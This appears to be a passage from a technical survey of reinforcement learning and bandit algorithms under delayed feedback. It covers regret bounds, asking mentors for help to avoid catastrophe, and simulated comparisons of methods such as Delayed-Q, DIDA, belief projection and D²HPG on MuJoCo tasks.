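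In a stochastic bandit, each advert has a fixed average reward. In an adversarial bandit, the rewards can change in any way from visitor to visitor, as if an opponent had chosen them. Regret here compares the learner with the single advert that turns out best overall. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, concluded that delay adds to the regret in stochastic problems and multiplies it in adversarial ones.

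The multiplication comes from a simple method that runs d + 1 copies of an ordinary learner in turn. With 25 copies, each copy's last result arrives before its next turn, so it can work as if there were no delay. But the copies don't share what they learn. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret without a delay is √(AK) = 1,000. Each copy serves 400 visitors and has a regret of √(100 × 400) = 200, so the total regret across the 25 copies is 5,000.

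A single learner that uses every result as it arrives does better. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) gives an adversarial bound of √(AK) + √(dK log A), so the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. For stochastic bandits, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour report in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) that delay adds regret only of the order of the expected delay.

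| Delay | Copies, adversarial | One learner, adversarial | One learner, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 24 | 5,000 | 2,050 | 1,024 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 3,140 | 1,099 |

At a delay of 99, the bound for the copies is no better than losing a full reward on every visitor.

The adversarial learner loses more because its old results can be out of date, whereas if the averages are fixed, a purchase from 24 visitors ago is as informative as a new one. Suppose the rewards stay the same for 25 visitors and then change at random. With a delay of 24, the learner has to choose adverts for a whole block of 25 before it sees any result from that block. It effectively makes 400 decisions, each covering 25 visitors. No advert is better in advance, but in hindsight the luckiest will be ahead by about 25 × √400 = 500.

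The delay can also depend on the result. Large purchases may take longer to confirm than small ones, for example, so the first results to arrive are not a fair sample. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that this matters more in linear bandits, where n known features describe each action and each result therefore also gives information about other actions. The loss due to delay then grows from about the largest expected delay of any action to √n times as much. With 100 features and an expected delay of 24, that is about 240 instead of 24.

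In an extreme case, the delay is proportional to the loss, as when a router learns how slow a path is only when the packet arrives. The extra regret is then about the average delay of the best action in an ordinary bandit, but in a linear bandit it can be as large as the longest possible delay, even if the best action has no delay.

### Random delays in an MDP

Howson and colleagues study a model in which the record of each episode arrives whole, after a random delay. The learner knows the rewards but not the transitions. The delays are independent and have a finite average, which the learner does not need to know.

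One technique for stochastic bandits keeps a separate queue of results for each action, from which the learner draws. It does not carry over easily to Markov decision processes, because the learner can't sort a record by state and action before it arrives. Howson and colleagues instead bound the number of records that can be missing at once. With an average delay of 100 episodes and K = 10,000 episodes in total, their bound is about 160 records.

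Suppose the learner has received at least 160 results for "forward" in cell 3, and the rover visits cell 3 at most once at any given step of an episode. The missing records can then at most double the number of results for that step, so the margin of error is at most √2 times as wide as it would be without a delay. The delay seriously hurts the learner only before that, while it has few results, so the delay adds a term to the regret bound that does not grow with K, apart from logarithmic factors.

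The term can still be very large. It is proportional to HSA times the average delay, and for UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm, the multiplier is at least H²S. With 20 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps and an average delay of 100 episodes, the product is at least 200 million. An agent can lose at most 10 per episode, so the bound doesn't rule out the maximum possible loss until the agent has played at least 20 million episodes.

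Howson and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for a learner that updates its policy whenever a record arrives and for a learner that waits until it has collected enough new data. Waiting makes the process more like one without delays, but the learner uses some of the data later than it could.

### Costs that change between episodes

In an adversarial MDP, the transition probabilities stay the same, but the cost of each state-action pair can change arbitrarily from episode to episode. Regret compares the learner's total cost with that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The learner eventually sees an episode's costs for every state-action pair under full information, but only for those on its own path under bandit feedback.

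Lancewicki and colleagues allow both the costs and the trajectories to arrive late, with delays of any length, and assume that the learner does not know the transitions. Under full information, their regret grows with √(K + D), where D is the sum of the delays of all episodes. Running copies of a learner would give a bound that grows with √(K(D_max + 1)). If K is 10,000 and 100 of those episodes have a delay of 1,000 while the others have none, the first square root is about 330 and the second is about 3,160.

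A record that never arrives would make even the sum of the delays very large. The learner can ignore records that are too late, because ignoring one adds at most H, the largest possible cost of an episode, to the regret.

The Delayed OPPO algorithm estimates the long-run cost Q(s, a) of each action a in state s under the policy that produced the record. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(−ηQ), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if two actions each have probability 0.5 and their estimated costs are 2 and 1, a learning rate of 0.1 changes their probabilities to about 0.48 and 0.52.

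The proof compares this learner with an imaginary one that has no missing records and also sees the costs of the coming episode. At each state and step, the imaginary learner has a regret of at most log(A)/η. The real learner's probabilities differ from it because of the missing records, and each missing record adds at most ηH² to the regret of an episode. An episode with a delay of seven is missing seven times, so the missing records add up to D over the whole run. Together with the effect of seeing one episode ahead, the difference is at most ηH²(K + D). The best learning rate balances the two parts and gives

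2H√((K + D) log A),

which H steps turn into a bound of order H²√(K + D) when the learner knows the transitions. A larger learning rate would adapt faster, but it would also make every missing record matter more.

### Data from a policy that has since changed

Under bandit feedback, the learner has to estimate the costs of actions it did not take. It uses importance weighting, which divides each observed cost by the probability of observing it. Suppose the rover reaches cell 3 in every episode, sends "forward" from there with probability 0.1, and then has a total cost of 2. The estimate is 2/0.1 = 20 in a tenth of the episodes and 0 in the rest, so it averages 2, the true cost.

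Large estimates do limited damage if the learner uses them at once, because they belong to actions that the policy rarely takes. But by the time a late record arrives, the policy may send "forward" with probability 0.5. In the proof, an error counts in proportion to the average squared estimate times the action's current probability. The average squared estimate here is 0.1 × 20² = 40, so the product is 40 × 0.1 = 4 without a delay and 40 × 0.5 = 20 with it.

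Lancewicki and colleagues could therefore prove only a rate of (K + D)^(2/3) for bandit feedback with adversarial costs. Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) improved the rate to √(K + D) in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*. If K + D is a million, the improvement is from 10,000 to 1,000. They assume that the learner doesn't know the transitions, and that trajectories arrive on time and only the costs are late.

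Jin and colleagues first treat each deterministic policy as one action in a bandit problem. This makes the effect of missing records easy to bound, but even six states, two actions and ten steps give 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, policies. They then prove the same rate for an efficient algorithm, and reduce its dependence on the numbers of states and actions by adapting the importance weights to the delay.

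*Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (2023) uses a correction that is simple to calculate. If π_old(a | s) is the probability of the action when the agent took it and π_now(a | s) is its probability when the cost arrives, the correction factor is

π_old(a | s) / max{π_old(a | s), π_now(a | s)}.

In the example, the correction factor is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which reduces the estimate from 20 to 4 and the product in the proof from 20 to 0.8. It also biases the estimate, which now averages 0.4 instead of 2. If the probability had risen only from 0.1 to 0.11, the average would be about 1.8, so the correction works well when the policy changes slowly. If the action has become less likely, the correction does not change the estimate.

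Kulkarni and colleagues, who delay feedback on purpose, filter whole episodes instead. To estimate how often an old policy visits a state and action, they accept each later episode with a probability of one half times the ratio of the old to the new action probabilities. For example, if the old policy chose "forward" half the time and the new one chooses it 60 per cent of the time, they accept an episode with "forward" with probability ½ × 0.5/0.6, or about 0.42, and one with "stay" with probability ½ × 0.5/0.4, or about 0.63. Half of the accepted episodes then contain "forward", as they would under the old policy.

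The learner can compute the ratios between the two policies without knowing the transition probabilities, which are the same under both and cancel out. But in episodes with several steps it has to multiply the ratios, and the method requires the product to stay below 2, so it works only while the old and new policies remain similar.

The table compares the bounds for unknown transitions, omitting constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with K or D. Here S counts each state once per step, so 20 states and 10 steps give S = 200. The last column uses S = 200, A = 5 and H = 10.

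| Result | What is late | Costs the learner sees | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancewicki and colleagues | costs and trajectories | all | HS√(AK) + H√(SD) | 4,500√K + 140√D |
| Lancewicki and colleagues | costs and trajectories | own path | S√A K^(2/3) + H²D^(2/3) | 450K^(2/3) + 100D^(2/3) |
| Jin and colleagues | costs | own path | HS√(AK) + H(SA)^(1/4)√D | 4,500√K + 56√D |
| *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization* | costs | own path | H²S√(AK) + H³√D | 45,000√K + 1,000√D |
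| Kulkarni and colleagues | costs | own path | H^(5/2)√(SAK) + H³√D | 10,000√K + 1,000√D |
| Lower bound | costs | own path | H√(SAK) + H√D | 320√K + 10√D |

The 2023 bound removed the numbers of states and actions from the delay term. The 2026 bound is the first to match the lower bound in S, A, K and D together, but it depends more strongly on episode length. For the example, the 2022 bound is therefore still smaller in both terms. With ten steps, the 2026 bound has the smaller first term only if there are more than 100 states per step. Kulkarni and colleagues also list a 2025 bound by Zierahn and others with the best possible delay term, H√D, but it also has a term proportional to the longest delay.

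### When an early signal helps

A learner may get a hint before the full result arrives. A clinic testing five treatments might see at an early check-up whether a patient is better, unchanged or worse, but not learn whether the patient has recovered until it has treated another 100 patients. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, asked when such a hint reduces regret.

The regret depends on whether the relationship between the signal and the outcome is fixed. If each check-up result leads to recovery with a fixed probability, the regret is of order √((A + min{S, d})K), where S is now the number of possible signals. If that relationship can change arbitrarily, the regret is of order √((A + d)K), the same as without a signal. For the clinic with 10,000 patients, the two expressions are about 280 and 1,020.

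Their algorithm, MetaBIO, estimates the missing result from past ones. If a patient is better at the check-up and the clinic already has at least 100 final results for such patients, the algorithm immediately uses their average loss, reduced slightly to allow for error. Otherwise it waits for the patient's final result. The total delay is then at most 2Sd² = 60,000, whereas waiting for every result would make it a million.

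The effectiveness of the treatments may change. If a drug stops making most patients better by the check-up, the signal will show this early. The signal fails only when "better" stops predicting recovery in the same way. It also doesn't improve the rate if there are at least as many possible signals as rounds of delay, because the learner then needs too many results to learn what each signal means.

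### Mistakes while the feedback is outstanding

All the MDP bounds above assume that the environment resets after each episode. If the rover drives into the pit, it loses the remaining rewards of that episode and starts the next one back at the beginning. With a delay of 100 episodes, it can fall in 100 times before the learner receives the first report. Howson and colleagues note that a learner without new data may keep the same policy and repeat its poor decisions. In their bound, these decisions add a fixed loss that matters less as the run gets longer, but an operator with only one real rover would lose it in the first fall.

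Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that the usual goal of shrinking average regret assumes that catastrophe is impossible. An agent that runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps has a tiny average risk per step, but only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. They therefore use the product of the survival probabilities as the objective, and require the total difference from a mentor's survival probability to approach zero.

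*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one, so better exploration cannot solve the problem and the agent needs information from someone else.

### Mentors who answer within the same step

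In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent considers the most probable models of its world and chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best. If a mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, the agent defers and the mentor picks the action for that step. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. With enough pessimism, the agent is also unlikely to cause a specified kind of event that has never happened before. The calculations are intractable in general, and the results don't cover a mentor who responds late.

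Plaut, Zhu and Russell make the same assumption about timing. When their agent asks the mentor for help, it immediately learns what the mentor would do in the current situation and receives the payoff of that action. The agent asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Otherwise, it follows a policy learned from the mentor's earlier answers.

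If a single number describes each situation, the bound on the added risk of catastrophe over T steps shrinks as T^(−1/3), and the number of questions grows as T^(5/6). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million steps give an added risk of about 1 per cent and 100,000 questions. The proof requires that the mentor's policy belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Without such a restriction, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

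The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to MDPs with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. It states that in the standard model, where catastrophe is impossible, the agent may see the mentor's answer after it has acted, whereas in both models that allow a catastrophe, it sees the answer before acting.

A comparable guarantee for mentors who answer late would need some further assumption. It may not exist yet, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell do not include it among their open problems. Suppose the rover reaches an unfamiliar fork where one branch leads to the pit, and it has to move at once. If the mentor's answer comes one step later, no algorithm can guarantee more than an even chance of survival. If the rover can safely stand still and the fork does not change, it loses one step by waiting for the answer. It could also ask about the fork before reaching it, if it knew the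 fork was coming.

Their proof makes an assumption, called local generalisation, that could help to judge an old answer. If the agent in situation x takes the mentor's action for situation x′, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For a late answer, x′ is the situation in which the agent asked and x is the one it is in now. If L is 0.01 per metre and the rover has moved two metres since asking, using the old answer adds at most 0.02 to the risk of catastrophe.

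Such small risks accumulate. If the mentor's current advice would always be safe, an agent that used 100 answers, each adding the full 0.02 to the risk, would survive with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The existing algorithm avoids this by reusing an answer only in a very similar situation. When one number describes each situation and there are a million steps, it allows a distance of 0.0001, so the agent could not reuse an answer about a place two metres back. It could still store the answer for the next time it is in that place.

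## Simulations with a fixed delay

A method with a poor worst-case guarantee can still do well on ordinary tasks. Researchers have tested methods for handling a fixed delay in simulated mazes, video games and simulated robots. The older methods in these tests use late readings mainly to work out the current state, while most of the newer ones also use them to correct what the agent has learned.

### Four small environments in 2007

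Walsh and colleagues compared agents that wait, ignore the delay, learn on augmented states, or use Model Based Simulation, which predicts the present state by simulating the most likely result of each queued action. Every agent learned from scratch for 200 episodes of at most 300 steps. The score was the average total reward per episode over ten runs, so it reflects both early mistakes and final skill.

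The first environment was a W-shaped maze with its exit at the top of the middle branch and a penalty of 1 for every step. Memoryless agents could not find the right moment to turn up the middle branch and went back and forth between the outer ones. At longer delays, the best of them did worse than an agent moving at random. The waiting agent did well, but at a delay of ten it needed 11 steps for every move. The predicting agent soon reached the best possible score at every delay up to ten. An augmented learner that estimated one-step transitions did about as well, but its planning took too long at delays above five.

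In a second version of the maze, each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. At this slip rate, the error bound for Model Based Simulation is uninformative once γ exceeds 0.77. With a delay of five, the chance that all five queued moves went as predicted was 17 per cent. The predicting agent still matched the augmented learner, which takes every possible position into account, and beat all the others. This is probably because the best move is usually the same in neighbouring cells of a corridor, so a prediction that is off by one cell often still leads to the right move.

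Waiting was a much worse choice in the third environment, an open area with two puddles where each step in a puddle carried a large penalty. While the agent stood in a puddle waiting for its readings to catch up, it kept incurring the penalty, so it scored poorly at long delays.

The last environment was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Waiting was impossible because the car keeps rolling. Prediction again did best, but at many delays a memoryless agent came close. Walsh and colleagues attribute this to the small effect of each action. The car's position and speed change so little in a few steps that the right action for the old state is usually still right.

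### Step-by-step prediction with neural networks

Model Based Simulation needs a list of states or a grid laid over them, which is impractical for a video game. Delayed-Q, the algorithm in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, also uses a learned model to predict the state after the queued actions and acts on that prediction, but it can use neural networks in place of the list. Before training on a record, it pairs each action with the state in which the action took effect, so that the reward goes to the right action.

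Derman and colleagues tested Delayed-Q on 14 tasks at execution delays of 5, 15 and 25 steps, with five runs for each. They compared it with a standard learner that ignores the delay and one that receives the queue as extra input. Delayed-Q had the highest average score in 39 of the 42 experiments. The three exceptions were all Atari games at a delay of five steps.

Only 18 of Delayed-Q's 39 wins are evidence for learned prediction. They came from the 18 experiments that used learned models, all of which it won. In the other 24 experiments, on eight Atari games, learning to predict game images was too hard, so the agent predicted with the game simulator itself, which the baselines did not have to help them.

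In Cartpole, one of those tasks, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, up to 500. The noisy version slightly changes the masses of the cart and pole at every step.

| Delay | Delayed-Q | Queue as input | Ignoring the delay | Delayed-Q, noisy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 489 | 453 | 27 | 435 |
| 15 | 414 | 192 | 30 | 251 |
| 25 | 324 | 41 | 41 | 60 |

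Without noise, the motion of the cart and pole is deterministic, so the delay would not lower a perfect predictor's score once it had control. The fall from 489 to 324 therefore reflects imperfect learning. With noise, the score at a delay of 25 is only 60, although Derman and colleagues describe this as performing well. Even 60 overstates the method's performance, because they filled the initial queue with good commands from an agent trained without a delay. The pole would probably have stayed up for the first 25 steps under any method. This may also be why the agent that ignores the delay scores higher at a delay of 25 steps than at a delay of five.

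They also replaced the learned model with the simulator in noisy Cartpole. The difference in score between the two grew with the delay, and they estimate that a better model could raise the reward by 20 to 30 per cent.

A method by Liotet trains a network to encode the whole belief, rather than a single predicted state, as a short list of numbers that the policy takes as input. The method gave satisfactory results in deterministic and random environments.

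### Training on states that arrive too late to act on

Most later methods use an actor-critic design. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates their long-run value. Training adjusts the actor to favour actions with higher estimates. Only the actor has to work in real time. The critic learns from stored records, after the delayed readings have arrived.

The usual test is MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard tasks such as making a two-legged "HalfCheetah" run. HalfCheetah has six motors, so a delay of 25 steps adds 150 numbers to the 17 that describe the state in the actor's input. The usual baseline is soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its choices. "Augmented SAC" is SAC with the last reading and the queue as input.

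Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, first train an expert without a delay and then teach a delayed agent to copy it. Their method, DIDA, works as follows:

1. The expert controls the body for a first round, and the program stores each augmented state with the expert's action.
2. The imitator learns to produce that action from the augmented state alone.
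3. The imitator takes control. The expert, which sees the present state, supplies the action it would have taken at each step.
4. The program adds these examples to the data, trains the imitator again and returns to step 3.

The third step matters because an imitator makes mistakes that the expert never would, and it needs examples of how to recover from them.

If several present states are possible, the imitator learns to choose each action with the probability that the expert would take it. On the slope described earlier, the rover had a probability of 0.8 of being in cell 4, where the expert would go forward, and was otherwise in cell 5, where the expert would stay. A perfect imitator would therefore send "forward" 80 per cent of the time, for an average value of 6.20, although always staying was worth 7.18. The imitator doesn't learn caution because the expert, which observes the present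 state, has no reason to be cautious.

With a delay of five steps, DIDA learned faster than the other methods on four MuJoCo tasks and came close to its final score within half a million steps. The comparison may favour DIDA, because Liotet and colleagues updated SAC only once every 50 steps on these tasks to save time. On a pendulum task, where they updated SAC at every step, augmented SAC learned faster than DIDA.

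DIDA scored far below its expert on HalfCheetah and slightly above it on Swimmer. Liotet and colleagues suggest that the start of each episode explains both results. The delayed agent takes over after a few random actions, which leave the HalfCheetah on its head but may give the swimmer some initial speed.

An expert of this kind requires an undelayed version of the environment, but *Belief Projection-Based Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs only the delayed one. The actor receives the augmented state, while the critic receives the actual state, which the program fills in once it is known. For a rover with a delay of ten steps, the critic learns 12 values, one for each pair of cell and command, instead of 12,288, one for each pair of augmented state and command. The actor then learns to choose actions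 with a high average value over the states that actually followed.

The smaller critic is an approximation because the value of being in cell 4 depends partly on the information the rover will have over the next few steps, which the cell alone does not determine. When nothing is random, the best value depends only on the present state, so this problem does not arise.

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise in which the agent learns from a critic for a shorter delay than its own. An agent with a delay of 25 steps, for example, could learn from a critic for a delay of five steps. That critic is much easier to train than a critic for 25 steps, and it leaves out less than a critic for no delay. Belief projection is the special case in which the critic's delay is zero.

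The paper that introduced AD-SAC compared it with the other methods on nine MuJoCo tasks at a delay of 25 steps, with ten runs each. A score of 0 means a method did no better than random actions, and 1 means it did as well as SAC without a delay. The table gives the results for six of the tasks.

| Task | Augmented SAC | DIDA | Belief projection | AD-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
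| Hopper | 0.13 | 0.27 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Reacher | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Swimmer | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.36 | 2.52 |

On the first three tasks, the two methods on the right keep most of the undelayed score, while augmented SAC learns almost nothing. On Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, every method does well. The target stays in place throughout the episode, so an old reading of its position is still correct 25 steps later.

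Wu and colleagues set the auxiliary delay to zero for this test, which makes the methods in the two columns on the right the same in principle. The difference between their results is therefore not evidence for short auxiliary delays. AD-SAC also estimates values over several steps at a time, and the difference must come from this or other training details.

Another experiment tried auxiliary delays from zero to five steps on nine MuJoCo tasks, with a total delay of 50 steps and random noise disturbing the actions a tenth of the time. The gain for each task was measured as the improvement of the best auxiliary delay over zero. Because zero was one of the options, the gain could not be negative. It was 0.16 on one task and at most 0.05 on the other eight, and most of these small gains were within one standard deviation of zero. The benefit was clearer on Acrobot, a simpler task in which the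 agent swings up a jointed arm, but the best auxiliary delay varied irregularly with the total delay.

### Merging augmented states that mean the same thing

If the rover's wheels never slip, the augmented states (3; forward, forward), (4; stay, forward) and (5; stay, stay) all mean that it is in cell 5, so an agent has no reason to learn about them separately. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges all augmented states that give the same belief. This leaves the rover with six states, down from 24 at a delay of two steps and from 6,144 at a delay of ten.

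When transitions are deterministic, the best policy for the merged problem is provably also best for the delayed one, so merging loses no reward. A standard bound on the experience needed also no longer depends on the delay.

With random transitions, merging can lose reward even if the beliefs are identical, as in Liotet's example of the two routes. For this case Lee and colleagues use a general bound on the loss:

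(2 / (1 − γ)) × (C₁ + γξC₂ / (2(1 − γ))).

Here C₁ is the largest error in expected reward that merging causes, C₂ is the largest total error in the transition probabilities, and ξ is the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, C₁ = 0 and C₂ = 0.01, the agent can lose up to 0.9 out of a possible 10.

Finding out which augmented states to merge would itself take a lot of data when states are continuous. The version that Lee and colleagues use in their main tests, D²HPG, avoids this step. In a deterministic world the merged problem is simply the original problem without a delay, so the program can work with that directly:

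1. When late readings arrive, it rebuilds the record as an agent without a delay would have seen it.
2. It trains an undelayed actor and critic on these rebuilt records.
3. It trains the delayed actor by belief projection, and also adjusts it so that the average and spread of its actions match those of the undelayed actor.

The program never has to run the body without a delay, which is an advantage over DIDA. But the experiments test this shortcut rather than the merging.

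The comparison covers six MuJoCo tasks at delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, with five runs of a million steps each. The next table gives the scores for HalfCheetah and for a cart that balances a pole. Without a delay, SAC scored 8,608 on HalfCheetah and 964 on the cart task. "Step-by-step prediction" is delayed SAC, which *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* describes as Delayed-Q adapted to continuous actions. VDPO is another method that copies an undelayed policy.

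| Method | HalfCheetah, 5 | HalfCheetah, 10 | HalfCheetah, 20 | Pole, 5 | Pole, 10 | Pole, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 | 32 | 21 | 24 |
| Step-by-step prediction | 1,753 | 555 | 553 | 926 | 714 | 68 |
| Augmented SAC | 2,131 | 946 | 111 | 936 | 932 | 341 |
| VDPO | 4,820 | 3,329 | 2,342 | 765 | 597 | 19 |
| Belief projection | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 | 946 | 920 | 568 |
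| D²HPG | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 | 950 | 937 | 637 |

D²HPG had the highest score in 14 of the 18 comparisons, including all six at a delay of 20. D²HPG includes belief projection, so the difference between the last two rows shows how much the undelayed actor adds. Across the six tasks, it adds 0 to 17 per cent at a delay of five and 12 to 53 per cent at a delay of 20.

The scores are averages over all of training, so slow learning lowers them. This may partly explain why belief projection reaches only a third of the undelayed HalfCheetah score at a delay of 20 here, but 87 per cent at a delay of 25 in tests by Wu and colleagues. Such scores are comparable only with others from the same paper.

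A delayed agent can exceed the undelayed score. On the Ant task, VDPO scored 4,373 at a delay of five, while SAC scored 3,279 without a delay. A delay cannot raise the best achievable reward except through a lucky start, so the undelayed agent was probably far from the best possible policy.

The simulated bodies move almost deterministically, so the delayed agents miss out on reward mostly because learning is difficult, not because the delay makes the loss unavoidable.

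### Where prediction errors build up

The pole task shows most clearly the effect of small prediction errors adding up. At a delay of five steps, step-by-step prediction scored almost as much as the undelayed agent. At ten steps it fell to 714, while augmented SAC scored 932 using the same reading and queue. The information was therefore sufficient, and the loss came from how the predicting agent used it. At 20 steps, step-by-step prediction scored 68 and D²HPG scored 637.

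The errors build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose one prediction is off by at most ε, and the body's motion can multiply an existing error by up to L in each step. After d steps the error can be as large as

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(d−1)) = ε(1 − L^d) / (1 − L).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this total is 0.06 after five steps and 0.57 after 20. Errors grow this way when a pole has started to fall, since a small error in its angle soon becomes a large one. If L is below 1, the body's own dynamics shrink small errors and the total stays bounded however long the delay is, so an old reading and the queue together still give a good estimate of the current state.

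Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays*, use a network that forecasts each missing state directly from the last reading and the queue, without feeding one forecast into the next. Direct forecasting has the stronger guarantee if its error is smaller than the sum above. It may not be, because forecasting 20 steps ahead is harder than forecasting one.

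In tests on D4RL, a collection of recorded robot data, direct forecasting reduced the build-up of error. The forecast states also let the critic estimate values over several steps at a time, which speeds up learning. On MuJoCo, *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* reports substantially better results for this method than for augmented SAC, belief projection, auxiliary short delays and several step-by-step predictors.

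### A critic with hindsight

All these agents need more than the last reading when they act. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz tested whether better training can help an actor that has only that reading. Their actor is memoryless, which suits robots that have little time or memory for each decision. During training, the critic receives the old reading, the action and the true state at the time of the action. The program takes that state from the reading that arrives d steps later in the same recorded episode. The program discards the critic after training.

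For example, suppose a rover often sends "forward" after a reading of cell 3, and according to the records it was usually in cell 5 by then. The critic learns that "forward" in cell 5 leads to the pit, so the actor becomes less likely to send it after a reading of cell 3. The actor still cannot tell whether the rover is in cell 5.

The experiments covered eight tasks from DelayBench, a set of standard control tasks with added delays, at delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. For every combination, 20 agents were trained and each was tested in 20 episodes. DelayBench fits a decreasing curve to the average returns and reports the curve's average height between delays of 0 and 16. On this scale, 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the best return any method achieved in a single episode at any delay.

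The table gives results for six tasks. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

| Task | PPO | SAC | SAC, hindsight critic | SAC, queue as input | SAC, queue and hindsight critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Reacher | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
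| Swimmer | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Walker2d | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The hindsight critic greatly improved SAC on Pendulum and HalfCheetah but made little difference on several other tasks. Among the methods without the queue, SAC with this critic had the highest score on four of the eight tasks, and PPO had the highest on three. At a delay of 16 steps, the actor with a hindsight critic also performed poorly.

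López and Cruz conclude that hindsight helps SAC about as much as adding the queue or a predicted state does. This is roughly true for HalfCheetah but not for Reacher, where the queue raised the score from 0.51 to 0.86 and the hindsight critic did not raise it. Hindsight also works well combined with a predicted state. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored 0.35 with a predicted state as extra input, and 0.54 when the hindsight critic was added.

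Small differences in these scores mean little. Without a delay, the hindsight critic receives the same state twice, so it should learn as well as an ordinary critic. Yet its average return was 19 per cent lower on Hopper, 13 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and 10 per cent higher on Walker2d, even with 20 training runs.

The results for the inverted pendulum also conflict with those of Lee and colleagues. With the queue as input, SAC scored 0.02 on DelayBench, which means it failed at almost any delay. In the earlier comparison, augmented SAC balanced a pole nearly as well at a delay of ten steps as without a delay. Both tasks are versions of the same one, so the conflict probably comes from differences in the length of training or the details of the code. A poor score for one of these methods may therefore reflect its training as much as the method itself.

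### Noise, known delays and states that always arrive

Lee and colleagues tested D²HPG at a delay of ten steps, adding random noise to the motors to make the body less predictable. With noise of up to 5 per cent of the maximum motor command, D²HPG kept at least 90 per cent of its noise-free score on all five tasks. At 10 per cent noise it kept between 65 and 84 per cent, and belief projection kept between 69 and 89 per cent.

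D²HPG scored higher than belief projection without noise, but not always with it. Multiplying the noise-free scores by the shares that remained under noise gives about 2,960 for D²HPG on HalfCheetah and 3,200 for belief projection. D²HPG also falls behind on Hopper and Humanoid but stays ahead on Ant and Walker2d. Its undelayed actor is a good guide only when the agent can roughly estimate its current state.

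There is little evidence from outside simulated bodies and games. Liotet and colleagues tested DIDA on historical euro-dollar exchange rates, with a decision every minute and a delay of ten seconds. The delayed agent made a profit on data from 2019, but a test on past prices leaves out any effect the agent's trades would have had on the market.

Nearly all these methods also require that the program eventually receive the true state, as it does from a late but accurate sensor. If some readings never arrive or show only part of the state, the program cannot fill in the record this way. López and Cruz suggest training a network to estimate the missing states from the whole episode, but they have not yet tested this.

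The delay also has to be known. An actor with a hindsight critic learns how far the body usually moves between a reading and the action, and that distance changes if the delay does. Step-by-step prediction is more flexible because its model covers only one step. Derman and colleagues trained Delayed-Q at a delay of 10 steps, then ran it at delays from 5 to 15 without retraining. It performed better at the shorter delays and worse at the longer ones, much as an agent trained for each delay would. The agent only had to apply its model once for each action in the queue, but it needed a record of which actions were still waiting.

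## Simulations with a varying delay

When the delay changes from step to step, an agent may receive nothing for several steps and then three readings at once. A newer reading can also arrive before an older one. Because the age of the newest reading varies, the agent has to know that age to work out which commands belong in the queue.

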